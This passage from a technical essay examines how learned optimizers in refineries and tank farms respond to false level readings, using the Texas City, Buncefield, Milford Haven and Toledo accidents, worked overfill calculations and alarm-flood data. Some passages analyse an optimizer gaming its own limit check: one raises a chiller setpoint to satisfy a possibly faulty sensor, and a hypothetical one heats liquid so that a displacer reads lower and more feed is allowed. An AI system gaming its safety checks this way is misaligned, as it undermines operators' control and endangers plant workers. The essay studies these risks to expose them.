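- train operators to check the AI's output against other sensors, including their own senses;
- preserve the skills needed to run equipment by hand;
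- consider first whether an established technology would meet the need.

The agencies also want vendors to tell customers if they find signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, a kind of disclosure that the contracts for the Buncefield switch did not require.

The columns at Yokkaichi and Big West satisfy part of this advice, since operators can return to conventional control. They fit less well with the advice on a human in the loop, because nobody approves each adjustment. Operators can stop the model, which a company could count as keeping them in the loop, but this is useful only if they can tell when to do it. The operators at Texas City could have stopped the feed at any time, but the false reading gave them no reason to.

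The guidance leaves each plant to set its own thresholds. The organizations that wrote it are mostly cybersecurity agencies, and they acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. It does not replace the rules on major hazards that regulators such as the HSE enforce.

### Whether optimizers run only in steady operation

The three accidents happened during an upset, a start-up and the filling of a tank. Optimizers mostly work in steady operation, so one could object that the accidents have little to do with them. If operators switch the optimizer off when trouble starts, it cannot give an unsafe command. ACPOS at Milford Haven, for example, played no known part in the accident there.

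Vendors describe a similar division of labour. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* has control systems managing steady operation and people handling departures from it. Axel Lorenz of Siemens, quoted in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, expects future systems to move plants between operating modes, which implies that most of today's do not.

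The objection is strongest for Texas City. None of the companies above reports using a learned optimizer to fill and heat an empty column. An article in a Refining India issue of PTQ (2025) says that the Yokkaichi model resumed control without retraining after a routine shutdown and restart, but it probably did so only once the column was running again.

Learned models already play a small part in start-ups. According to PTQ, staff at Big West use learned estimates of product quality to decide when to send start-up product to the finished-product tanks. Lorenz also wants automation to recognize start-ups and abnormal events and carry out approved procedures for them. Those procedures are fixed, so his proposal would not by itself put a learned optimizer in charge of a start-up.

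At Milford Haven, the boundary between steady operation and an upset was less clear, so someone would have had to decide when to switch an optimizer off. ENEOS's crude unit shows that learned systems can stay on through some large disturbances, such as a change of crude, but those changes are planned and frequent, unlike a storm that shuts down most of a refinery. Whether a system like ENEOS's would have stayed on that morning depends on the rule for switching it off, and the published accounts give more detail about the operators' right to do so than about when they should.

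The objection does not apply to Buncefield, because filling tanks from a pipeline was the depot's ordinary business. But none of the systems described above manages the filling of storage tanks, so any lesson from Buncefield for learned optimizers depends on an analogy with other vessels.

Switching an optimizer off also does not undo its earlier changes. It has already set the conditions in which the upset begins, as the high setpoint did in the one-tank example. CISA's concern about lost skills applies when an operator who rarely runs the column by hand then has to take over while it is running close to its limits.

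Imubit claims the opposite, that its controllers detect trouble early and so reduce emergency shutdowns and make start-ups smoother. This is plausible, since an upset that never develops needs no response, but the claim comes from the vendor. Both effects could occur at the same plant, which would then have fewer upsets but less margin in each one.

The objection limits how far the accidents apply to learned optimizers. It largely rules out direct control by an optimizer during a start-up like the one at Texas City, but it does not remove the risks from false readings in routine work or from the state in which an optimizer leaves a plant.

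### Whether three old accidents apply to modern plants

The other objection is that the three accidents are old and that people study them because they ended badly. A study of explosions alone will find broken instruments and poor decisions but miss the plants where the same faults did no harm. Three such cases cannot show how often a level reading fails or how often a failed reading leads to an overfill.

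Plants may also have improved, as Kerin believes control room displays have. Chemical Processing reports that 400 energy and chemicals executives surveyed by Schneider Electric, an automation supplier, rated their organizations at an average of 3.52 on a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 3, automation can recognize defined abnormal conditions and correct them within programmed limits.

Others in the industry describe less progress. The software company AVEVA says in *The biggest obstacle to the refinery of the future* (2026) that the vast majority of refineries still run much as they did a decade ago. According to PTQ's *The challenges of AI deployment* (2026), many refiners use decades-old systems. Sundeep Ravande, who runs the software company Innovapptive, says in the Chemical Processing article that many of its customers still rely on paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

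Executives have a reason to rate their own plants highly, and software companies have a reason to describe their customers as outdated. AVEVA's comparison goes back only to 2016, more than a decade after Texas City and Buncefield, so it does not show that refineries today resemble those of 2005. The 2022 fire at the Toledo refinery in Ohio, which also followed an overfill, is better evidence that the problem persists, though it too was chosen because of its outcome.

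Records of ordinary operation at the three sites partly address the objection of selection bias. At Texas City, most start-ups took the liquid above the transmitter's range, and the Buncefield gauge stuck about once a week. Investigators counted these events from plant records regardless of outcome, and almost all of them caused no harm. The counts cannot be applied to the whole industry, because the sites were still selected for their accidents, but they show that a fault can become routine long before it has visible consequences.

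Selection also affects the evidence on the other side. ENEOS Materials chose a column that suited the method, and vendors publicize projects that worked. A record without accidents is also weak evidence when accidents are rare. If serious events happen at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is:

P(no events) = e^(−λt)

This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/t. Four years without a serious event at Yokkaichi are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, or one event every 16 months. If we assume, only for the arithmetic, that all 90 of Imubit's applications ran for a year without a serious event, the upper limit would be one event per application every 30 years. At that rate, a company with ten applications could expect one event every three years. The true rates may be far lower, but the successes reported so far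 cannot establish that.

The objection is therefore right about frequency, and the three accidents do not support an estimate of how likely a learned optimizer is to cause an overfill. The objection is weaker against using them as examples of how an overfill can happen. A displacer submerged in warming liquid still gives a falling reading, and a controller that depends on that reading receives the same false information whether engineers programmed it or trained it.

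## What a learned optimizer does with a false reading

A false reading does damage through what a controller calculates from it, so a comparison of controllers has to start with that calculation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation for a learned optimizer that ran the cooling plants at a university and a commercial complex. The optimizer, which builds on the system in Google's data centres, chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and pump flow. In three-month tests, cooling used about 9% less energy than under the ordinary controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

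In simplified symbols, the optimizer's task is to choose the setpoints *a* that

maximize V̂(y, a)

subject to a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max

and ŷ(y, a) ≤ y_max

Here *y* stands for the current readings, and V̂ is the predicted value of the choice, such as energy saved or product made. The term ŷ is the highest reading the model predicts over a short period ahead, which was 15 minutes in the cooling system. The optimizer can guarantee the limits on *a* because it writes the setpoints itself. The limit on ŷ keeps the actual readings within bounds only if the prediction is correct, and Luo and colleagues found that no firmer guarantee was possible.

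The true level in the vessel appears nowhere in this formula. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulates building ventilation with the true quantity *x* kept separate from its reading:

y = clip(x + d + n, y_low, y_high)

The term *d* is slow drift, *n* is noise, and "clip" keeps the result within the instrument's range. Suppose the transmitter on the five-metre tank has drifted 0.6 metres low. A limit of 4.5 metres on the reading then allows a true level of 5.1 metres, which is above the rim.

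The cooling plant's optimizer may also have followed a false reading. Water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor in that pipe. A sensor inside one of the chillers read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so when that chiller was set to 45°F, the pipe sensor showed 43°F. The optimizer raised the chiller's setpoint to 47°F, which brought the pipe sensor to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the chiller's sensor was at fault. If the pipe sensor was reading low, the water was too warm. The two readings alone don't show which sensor was wrong, and the optimizer followed the pipe sensor because the limit was defined by it.

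### Four faults in one tank

The one-tank example can show how different controllers respond to each fault. The tank again has a steady draw of 20 cubic metres an hour, but its level transmitter now covers only the bottom half, so a reading of 100% means 2.5 metres.

Every half hour, a conventional optimizer writes a new setpoint for the flow loop on the inlet. It takes in as much feed as it can while keeping the predicted reading half an hour ahead at or below 90%. One extra cubic metre an hour adds 5 centimetres in that time, or two points on the transmitter, so the optimizer's choice is:

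F = D + (90 − r)/2

*F* is the feed, between 0 and 40 cubic metres an hour, *D* is the outflow and *r* is the reading in percent. The equation is an exact mass balance, and with true readings it brings the tank to 90% and holds it there. The simple loop controls the inlet valve directly and has a setpoint of 50%. A learned optimizer uses a trained network instead of the equation.

Suppose the optimizer takes *D* from the outlet valve's commanded position, and the valve sticks shut at a reading of 80%. The optimizer still uses an outflow of 20 and sets the feed to 25. Half an hour later the level is 3.25 metres, the reading is 100% and the feed drops only to 15. The tank overflows 1 hour and 40 minutes after the valve stuck. The simple loop does better because it closes the inlet as the reading rises, regardless of the outflow. The optimizer also does better if it takes *D* from a flow meter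 that correctly shows zero, but at Milford Haven the flow meter was wrong as well.

A learned optimizer usually has past commands among its inputs, and in the records it learns from, liquid nearly always flowed when a valve was commanded to open. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a field trial in which a learned controller and a conventional model-based one could control a home's heating and cooling only by changing the thermostat's setpoint. Both controllers used the return-air temperature, but the thermostat used its own sensor and often stopped the equipment early. The home therefore used less energy than the learned controller predicted, and the controller kept learning from biased examples. This did little harm in a house. A designer can narrow the gap between command and result by giving the model a measured valve position,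 as *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) does in a cooling controller for hotels.

**A saturated reading.** When the reading stays at 100%, the conventional optimizer sets the feed to 15, below the draw, until the level falls back into the transmitter's range. The simple loop also responds correctly, by shutting the inlet. But if the limit is set above the range, at 105%, the optimizer's formula gives a feed of 22.5 for as long as the reading stays at 100%, and the tank overflows in ten hours without the reading ever exceeding the limit. People do relax limits, as Luo and colleagues did several times when their optimizer could not take actions that the ordinary controller was taking.

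A learned optimizer may do worse. The cooling system's network learned from past examples to predict the highest reading in the next 15 minutes. A saturating transmitter never reads above 100%, so a network trained on its records would be unlikely to predict a higher reading. In those records, extra feed would also appear to leave a full-scale reading unchanged. Any feed rate would then satisfy a limit of 100%. If the limit were 90%, every feed rate might exceed it. When no option met its limits, the cooling system handed control back to the ordinary controller, which would be a good response to this fault.

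If the reading freezes at 80%, the conventional optimizer sets the feed to 25 every time, and the tank goes from 2 metres to overflowing in six hours. If it freezes at 95%, the tank slowly empties. As with the simple loop, the result depends on where the reading freezes. The optimizer causes harm more slowly than the loop, because the loop's integral keeps opening the valve while the optimizer repeats the same modest surplus. The optimizer's equation predicts a rise of ten points every half hour, which the reading never shows. But the optimizer starts each calculation from the current reading, so it doesn't accumulate the error.

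The software around a learned optimizer can also produce a frozen reading. In the cooling system, the program filled short gaps in the measurements with older values.

**A reading that moves the wrong way.** Suppose the transmitter is a displacer, as at Texas City, and the liquid has just covered it at 2.6 metres. The liquid is lighter than the calibration liquid, so the reading is 89%, and it falls two points every half hour as the tank warms. The optimizer has the correct equation and outflow, which is 20.

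| Hours | Reading | Level the reading implies | Feed chosen | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 2.23 m | 20.5 m³/h | 2.60 m |
| 1 | 85% | 2.13 m | 22.5 m³/h | 2.70 m |
| 2 | 81% | 2.03 m | 24.5 m³/h | 3.00 m |
| 3 | 77% | 1.93 m | 26.5 m³/h | 3.50 m |
| 4 | 73% | 1.83 m | 28.5 m³/h | 4.20 m |
| 4.5 | 71% | 1.78 m | 29.5 m³/h | 4.63 m |

The tank overflows after 4 hours and 54 minutes, and would overflow sooner with expansion, which the table leaves out. Each time the reading falls, the optimizer adds feed to use the extra room under the limit. If the reading had frozen at 89%, the tank would have taken two days to overflow. The simple loop would have kept the inlet shut for the whole period, because even a reading of 71% is well above its setpoint of 50%. The gap between the setpoint and the limit protected the simple loop, but an optimizer is designed to use up that gap.

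A learned optimizer could make the tank overflow even sooner. Suppose its training records came from warm-ups in which the liquid had often stood above the transmitter, as it did in most start-ups at Texas City. In those records, the readings would fall steadily whatever the feed. A network trained on them could predict that no feed would break the limit and choose the maximum of 40, and the tank would overflow in 1 hour and 12 minutes. This is an inference from an invented tank, but it shows how a learned model can fail to learn the relation between feed and level that the conventional equation contains.

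### Learning from faulty records

False readings enter the records that engineers use for training. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) makes the general point that a policy learned only from stored data may inherit or amplify faulty behaviour, because the training method cannot check the data against the plant. It proposes verifying a small set of records and training a classifier to compare the rest with this set, so that suspect records get less weight. However, a plant whose level transmitter has been wrong for years may have no verified records of high levels.

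Records can also mislead when every reading is true. The first version of the hotel controller used a model built by looking up similar moments in the building's logs. Ali and colleagues found that, for some rooms, the model had learned the pattern "hot room, open valve". The existing controller opens the cooling valve because the room is hot, but a model that has learned only the pattern may predict that opening the valve does not cool the room. A tank with a control loop on its outlet has the same pattern, since the outlet opens when the level is high. A model that treated the open outlet as the cause of the high level would recommend closing the outlet.

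The cooling optimizer had a related problem. The ordinary controller had kept many settings constant, so the network learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load and often ignored the settings completely. Its average error was low, so the usual accuracy measure did not reveal the fault. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what engineers expected. They then reduced the number of inputs, and later trained the network only on data from the optimizer's own experiments, though they had about ten times as much data from the ordinary controller.

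Experiments of that kind are much harder to justify on a column full of hot hydrocarbons. The usual alternative is to keep the learned controller close to recorded behaviour. Ali and colleagues found that every remedy that worked did this, and added a penalty for moving away from the policy already in use. This is sensible if the recorded behaviour was safe, but at Texas City it would have kept an optimizer close to the operators' habit of running the level high.

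Starting a controller with records from a poor policy can have a lasting effect, even if the controller keeps learning. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) reports an experiment on a simulated building in which researchers started a learned controller with records from a poorer, schedule-based policy. The controller's cost settled at $37.18 a day, 4.7% above the lowest cost they measured, $35.51. That penalty is small and concerns energy, so it is weak evidence about the size of any effect on safety.

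If a controller keeps learning in service, each bad reading also becomes a training example. Ali and colleagues put five checks between a reading and the forecasting model, including one for physically impossible values and one that caps the size of each learning step. The cap means one false reading can move the model only slightly, and the next true reading moves it back. But a reading frozen at 79% is physically possible, so it would pass the check for impossible values. At one learning step every five minutes, a reading that is wrong for three hours causes 36 steps in the wrong direction before a true reading arrives. Ali and colleagues say they have proposed this protection but not measured it, and their valve controller has so far run only in shadow mode, where the system logs its advice and nobody acts on it.

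### Estimates that share the false input

Learned systems often estimate a quantity from other readings, as the flash-point model at Big West does. An estimated level could replace the reading from a broken transmitter, but the model may rely heavily on that transmitter because it was usually the best guide to the level during training. Suppose the estimate gives 90% weight to the transmitter and 10% to the level calculated from the flows. In the last row of the table, the reading implies 1.78 metres and the true level is 4.63 metres, so the estimate is 2.06 metres. An operator who compared the estimate with the reading would find that they nearly agreed.

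A learned model can also give a confident answer in conditions its training data didn't cover. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with a controller trained on about a month of data from January and February. On 11 March, when the weather was much warmer than in that data, the controller shut off the cooling even though the space was above its temperature setpoint.

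One common protection is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ, since they tend to diverge on unfamiliar inputs. The cooling optimizer used ten networks. This may well catch an unusually warm day, but a false reading can be harder to detect because it looks ordinary. Readings that show a debutaniser at a 79% level with its outlet valve open are a familiar combination, and networks trained on thousands of examples of it would make similar predictions while the column overfilled.

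### How maximizing selects errors

An optimizer that compares many options tends to pick one that its model overrates. Suppose that 20 settings are equally good, and that the model estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The chosen setting therefore looks about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is, although no single estimate is biased. In general:

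E[max V̂] ≥ max E[V̂]

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from this property of averages and maxima, known as Jensen's inequality. Decision theorists call the bias the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), it can arise even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

The cooling optimizer scored up to 100,000 candidate actions at a time. If the errors in those scores were independent, the best-scoring action would look about 4.4 standard deviations better than it is. Similar settings have similar errors, so the real figure is lower.

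*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, argues that the option with the highest estimate can still be the best choice even if that estimate is too high, because the choice depends only on how the options rank. This reassurance largely holds for energy or throughput, where an overestimate means the plant gains less than the model predicted.

The argument does not hold for a limit. Suppose that 20 settings would each take the level one standard deviation of the model's error above its limit, and that the errors are again independent. Each setting then has a 16% chance of appearing safe, and there is a 97% chance that at least one does. The optimizer chooses among the settings that appear safe. Luo and colleagues guard against this by adding the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions to each prediction before comparing it with the limit. Under the same assumptions,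 this lowers the chance that a given unsafe setting passes to 2.3%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes to 37%. The protection depends on how well the networks' disagreement measures their actual error.

An error in a level reading favours some settings over others only if it varies with the settings, as it does with a submerged displacer. Heating the liquid lowers the displacer's reading, so a hotter setting leaves more room between the reading and the limit. An optimizer that controlled both heat and feed could learn to raise the heat and then the feed. Its predictions of the reading would be correct, and its networks should agree on them. No experiment described here shows this on a column, but the 47°F setpoint in the cooling plant came about in much the same way.

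### Experiments with faulty sensors

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared learned and conventional controllers in simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test chemical plant with 52 measured and 12 adjustable variables. The tests included sensor noise, drift and delays on the paper machine, and 21 kinds of disturbance, noise and sticking valves on the chemical plant. A controller failed if its score for broken limits, worst cases and recovery time fell below a set level. The table gives the share of deployed controllers that then failed, averaged over both plants.

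| Controller | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| Simple loops (PID) | 22.3% |
| Conventional model-based control | 18.7% |
| Conventional model-based control with tighter margins | 11.2% |
| Learned control without safety limits in training | 29.4% |
| Four learned methods designed for safety | 10.6% to 14.2% |
| Learned control with a test before deployment | 4.4% |

The plain learned controller did worst, but learned controllers designed for safety did better than simple loops and about as well as the most cautious conventional method. The method Jang and colleagues propose, shown in the last row, searches for conditions in which a controller fails, then accepts the controller, rejects it or falls back on conventional control. This protection depends on describing the plant's conditions correctly. When actual conditions differed from the description by 30%, failures rose to 19.4%, and recalibration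 reduced them to 9.2%. The tests combine several kinds of stress, so they do not show how much of the failure came from false readings.

Saad Saoud's simulation isolates the effect of sensor drift by comparing a controller that uses a drifting carbon dioxide sensor with an ideal one that uses the true concentration, in 20 zones over 30 days. The two controllers disagreed on 2.6% of decisions at normal drift and 7% at eight times that drift, but air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. Smoothing the readings increased the disagreement and did not noticeably improve the results.

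This is a fair warning against treating every wrong decision as dangerous. However, the controllers were simple on-off rules and the building was invented. Carbon dioxide settles at a new concentration when ventilation is fixed, whereas the level in a tank keeps rising as long as inflow exceeds outflow. Averages over 30 days can also hide the single event that matters in an overfill.

Older work shows that learned controllers can cope with some sensor faults. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, added two networks to a learned heating and cooling controller. One predicts the temperature from past readings, and the other chooses between the prediction and the sensor. The faults replaced the sensor's value with a random temperature at a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. The standard learned controller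 performed much worse under these faults, while the additions cut violations of the temperature limits by 85% to 97%. However, a value that jumps at random is much easier to reject than one that falls smoothly, as an operator would expect. The method also assumes a few days of clean data at the start.

*Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) studies a situation closer to an overfill, in which controllers manage the levels in fuel tanks. The learned controllers were more robust to random sensor noise than the conventional model-based one. Random noise averages out over many readings, but a stuck gauge gives the same wrong value each time.

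The standard tests rarely include the faults behind the three accidents. The Tennessee Eastman faults that *SensorSCAN* (2022) lists by type are step changes, greater variability, a drift in the reaction and sticking valves. None is a failed level sensor. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) uses the same plant to test language models as supervisors, and none of its 13 scenarios includes an artificial sensor or actuator fault. The trips in its tests also act on the true state of the plant, whereas a real trip depends on a device that can fail, as the Buncefield switch did.

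Simulations can include such faults. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) includes scenarios with frozen sensors and frozen controls, and *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) describes a simulated robot arm with one position sensor frozen. Good results in simulation would still need confirmation at a real site. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a learned controller did not fully reproduce its simulated performance during three days on site.

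### When the model notices the fault

A learned model may also notice a fault that people miss. At Milford Haven, an empty splitter contradicted the flow reading for more than four hours, but no display showed the two together and the operators were busy with other units. A model that receives readings from every instrument on a unit could compare them every few minutes, and ENEOS's crude unit, with 930 sensors, has inputs on that scale. An empty splitter downstream of a valve recorded as fully open would be unusual in almost any set of records.

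A controller can also act to gain information. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) trained a policy on a simulated system of three connected tanks to keep the levels within limits while making hidden faults easier to identify. Fault estimates were generally more accurate with this policy than with a simple proportional controller, and short bursts of action revealed more about the faults than the same effort spread over time. An optimizer might expose a frozen gauge in a similar way, by briefly changing the feed and checking whether the reading responds.

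Language models could do some of this comparison too. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes temperature, level and flow setpoints for a stirred tank, and its available signals include the mass balance mismatch.

Whether any of this helps depends on how the software responds to contradictory readings. The cooling optimizer had learned that two sensors disagreed, and it chose a higher setpoint instead of requesting recalibration. Luo and colleagues discovered this behaviour when they analysed the optimizer's decisions. Their separate data checks caught many faults automatically, but the team found others only by watching closely or because the plant had switched the optimizer off. The plant did this when readings went too far outside their limits or when no permitted action remained, so a reading frozen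 within its limits would not trigger a switch-off.

Detection also produces false alarms. Many combinations of readings are unusual during a storm or a start-up, and a model trained mostly on steady operation could flag all of them when operators have the least time to investigate.

### A verdict for each fault

None of these experiments tested a learned optimizer with a frozen, saturated or reversed level reading on a vessel that could overfill. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from the calculations and from related experiments. They apply to an optimizer with no separate check on its readings.

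| Fault | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Command taken for a state | Reproduce | A true measurement of flow or valve position among the inputs would reduce it |
| Saturated reading | Reproduce | A limit at or above the end of the instrument's range would amplify it |
| Frozen reading | Reproduce | A model that reports contradictions between instruments would reduce it |
| Reading that moves the wrong way | Amplify | A wide margin below the limit, or no control over the feed, would bring it back to reproduce |

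The last verdict is the least favourable because a falling reading gives the optimizer a reason to act. At Texas City, the board operator left the feed unchanged while the reading fell. An optimizer trying to maximize throughput would probably have increased the feed in response to the same reading.

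## Alarm floods and operator workload

An operator can still overrule a bad setpoint, given enough time and a signal that something is wrong. At Milford Haven, operators faced an alarm flood, with alarms arriving faster than anyone could deal with them. At Texas City and Buncefield, the alarms that mattered did not sound, and the people on duty were tired or had other work to do. Removing alarms can relieve a flood, but it doesn't help an operator who is missing a necessary alarm. A 2022 fire near Toledo, Ohio, involved both problems on the same evening.

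### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

HSE's investigation found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. If each operator had needed only ten seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, together they could have dealt with fewer than half.

Alarm systems rank alarms by priority so that operators know which to answer first. At Milford Haven, 87% of the configured alarms had high priority. If the alarms that sounded were in the same proportion, an operator who answered only the high-priority ones would still have faced about 240. The usual target is to give about 5% of alarms the highest priority. Hills, who compared alarm data from two companies with industry standards, found high priority assigned five to six times as often as the standards recommend, so Milford Haven was an extreme case of a common practice. An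 engineer who configures one alarm at a time has good reason to rate it high, because the harm from having too many high-priority alarms falls on all the other alarms.

About 25 minutes before the explosion, an alarm sounded for the flare drum, the vessel whose outlet pipe later broke. Nobody is known to have seen it. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. The operators may well have had enough time to cut the feed, but they had no clear guidance on when to shut the unit down.

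### Too few at Texas City and Buncefield

Only one high-level alarm went off at Texas City. It stayed on for the ten hours before the overflow, so it did not indicate that the liquid was still rising.

The board operator therefore had few useful alarms, and he also had a heavy workload. He was running two other units besides the one starting up, and he had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The CSB named insufficient staffing, fatigue and a poor display among the problems, and ruled out distraction. Fatigue plausibly contributed, because the evidence against the level reading built up over hours and a tired person is more likely to keep to an explanation that has worked before. But the silent alarms would have misled a rested operator too.

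At Buncefield, supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, five in a row. With overtime, some worked 84 hours in seven days. They had other duties besides the tanks and no fixed breaks. The amount of fuel passing through the site had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring Shell terminal had closed in 2002. Managers tried to add a supervisor, but another resigned as the new one arrived. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the supervisors resisted the extra post because it would have cut their overtime pay. Shortly before the accident, the operations manager offered his resignation because of the pressure.

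Supervisors had only one screen for the tanks, which added to their work. They opened a separate window for each tank, and the windows lay on top of one another. On the night of the accident, Tank 912's window was at or near the back, behind four others, so a supervisor had to choose to bring it forward to see it.

Supervisors had also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, which they used to track the boundaries between fuels in the Finaline and sometimes to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. Unlike the three alarms on the tank, the clock did not depend on the gauge. If someone had set it for 04:00, when the delivery needed to move, it would have rung 80 minutes before the overflow. But the supervisor on duty probably thought that another pipeline was filling the tank, and so would have had no reason to choose that time.

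### The Toledo fire

The refinery is in Oregon, Ohio, just east of Toledo, and BP operated it at the time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the fire to a small upset almost 24 hours earlier.

At about 19:10 on 19 September 2022, a board operator partly closed the water outlet of a drum at the top of a crude oil distillation tower. The drum separates water from naphtha. Engineers had replaced its water-level instrument that summer, but nobody had told the operators that on the new scale water began to spill into the naphtha at 69%, not 100%. The reading stopped at 69% at 23:45, and water flowed into the units downstream.

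The water raised the pressure in a row of heat exchangers that fed the naphtha hydrotreater, which cleans naphtha. A relief valve opened at about 03:20. Shortly after 07:00 it opened again, and a second valve opened and closed so violently that the pipe shook. At 08:12 a drain line broke off and about 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped. It did not ignite, and operators shut down the hydrotreater.

As at Milford Haven, the refinery shut down one unit but kept running another that depended on it. Naphtha from the crude tower could now go only to storage, and the valve on that line was too small for the flow during the upset. The level in the drum stayed above its highest alarm for most of the two hours from 13:30, and the pressure in the tower went too high 11 times during the day shift.

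Operators had also bypassed the coker gas plant, which removes sulphur compounds from gas by washing it with naphtha. They had shut off the naphtha, but gas could still pass from the plant's absorber tower through the bypass line to the fuel gas drum. That drum supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally holds only gas.

At 16:56 the night shift took all the light crude out of the feed, which upset the tower again, and the drum at the top filled quickly. At 17:41 a board operator opened the valve that sent naphtha to the gas plant, to relieve the drum. The absorber tower filled and its two high-level alarms came on, but an operator shelved them (temporarily hid them). Naphtha then ran through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum.

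The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 18:10. Six or seven minutes later, a board operator radioed the operators outside, who reported liquid above the top of the sight glass. He told them to drain the drum as fast as they could. They opened the drains to the flare system and the sewer, but naphtha came in faster than it left. Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, removed a cover from a side valve and released liquid onto the ground. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) says they may have thought the liquid was a solution of water and amine.

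At 18:39 a gas detector near the drum showed that the vapour in the air had reached the lowest concentration at which it could burn. The detector's horn sounded locally, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, so operators there could see the reading only if they looked for it. The vapour ignited at 18:46, probably at the crude furnace, and both brothers died. The day's events caused about $597 million in damage, including loss of use.

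At 19:04, a board operator realized where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve. It had been open for 83 minutes.

### What the flood explains

From 06:50 to 18:49 on 20 September, the console received 3,712 alarms. One board operator normally ran it, covering the crude tower, the hydrotreater, the gas plant and several other areas, but two were there that evening. The regular operator had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and a colleague with six years' experience on the board had come in to help. One of them told investigators that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

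The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that less overloaded operators might have found the source and closed the valve in time. That is likely, since the most frequent alarm between 17:30 and 18:45 was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. At 18:30 it went off 22 times in one minute. Investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

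The alarm flood does not explain why a tower could overflow into the fuel system. The same thing had happened in 2019, when operators opened the same valve during another upset and naphtha reached the same drum. Nobody was hurt, and the refinery's follow-up dealt only with a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant. The refinery had also identified, but never installed, a safeguard that would have closed the valve automatically when the absorber tower's level was high, however many alarms were sounding.

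The seven recommendations reflect both explanations. Four were for Ohio Refining Company, the refinery's current owner, to prevent overfilling with engineered controls that do not rely solely on people, widen its policy on abnormal situations, make clear that employees can stop unsafe work, and set limits for alarm floods. Two were for the American Petroleum Institute to provide guidance on overfilled vessels, and one was for the International Society of Automation (ISA) to provide targets for individual alarm floods.

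The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation on alarm floods as acceptable action on 19 December 2024, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. The refinery now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and its process control team reviews every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The summary describes a significant improvement on the crude unit's console but gives no figures. It does not cover the recommendation on engineered controls, which deals with the more direct cause.

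### Alarm rates against the benchmarks

Industry guidance commonly treats more than 10 alarms in ten minutes as a flood. For the period after a major upset, Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as definitely excessive and very likely to make the operator stop using the alarm system. The alarm rates in the two accidents, converted to alarms per ten minutes, compare as follows.

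| Period | Alarms | Alarms per ten minutes | Each, if two operators shared them equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, last 10.7 minutes | 275 | 257 | 129 |
| Toledo, 06:50 to 18:49 | 3,712 | 52 | 26 |
| Toledo, 17:30 to 18:45 | 765 | 102 | 51 |
| Toledo, busiest ten minutes of the night shift | 281 | 281 | 141 |

Milford Haven's alarm rate falls in EEMUA's worst category even if each operator dealt with only half the alarms. Peak alarm rates at Milford Haven and Toledo were close, but Toledo's flood lasted almost 12 hours, and after about 07:00 its rate was below the flood threshold in only two ten-minute periods.

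The ISA-18.2 standard uses a different measure, the share of time an alarm system spends in flood, and recommends keeping it below about 1% over at least 30 days. As the U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out, 1% of a month is about seven hours, and a plant can spend all seven in flood during one shift and still meet the target. Toledo's console exceeded 50 alarms in ten minutes for about four hours before the fire, which alone would be about 0.6% of a month.

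The day before the fire, the console looked normal, with 9.5 alarms an hour. On 20 September, the day of the fire, it averaged 254.5 an hour, about 27 times as many. Neither benchmark would have shown a problem with Tank 912 at Buncefield, because the tank gave no alarms.

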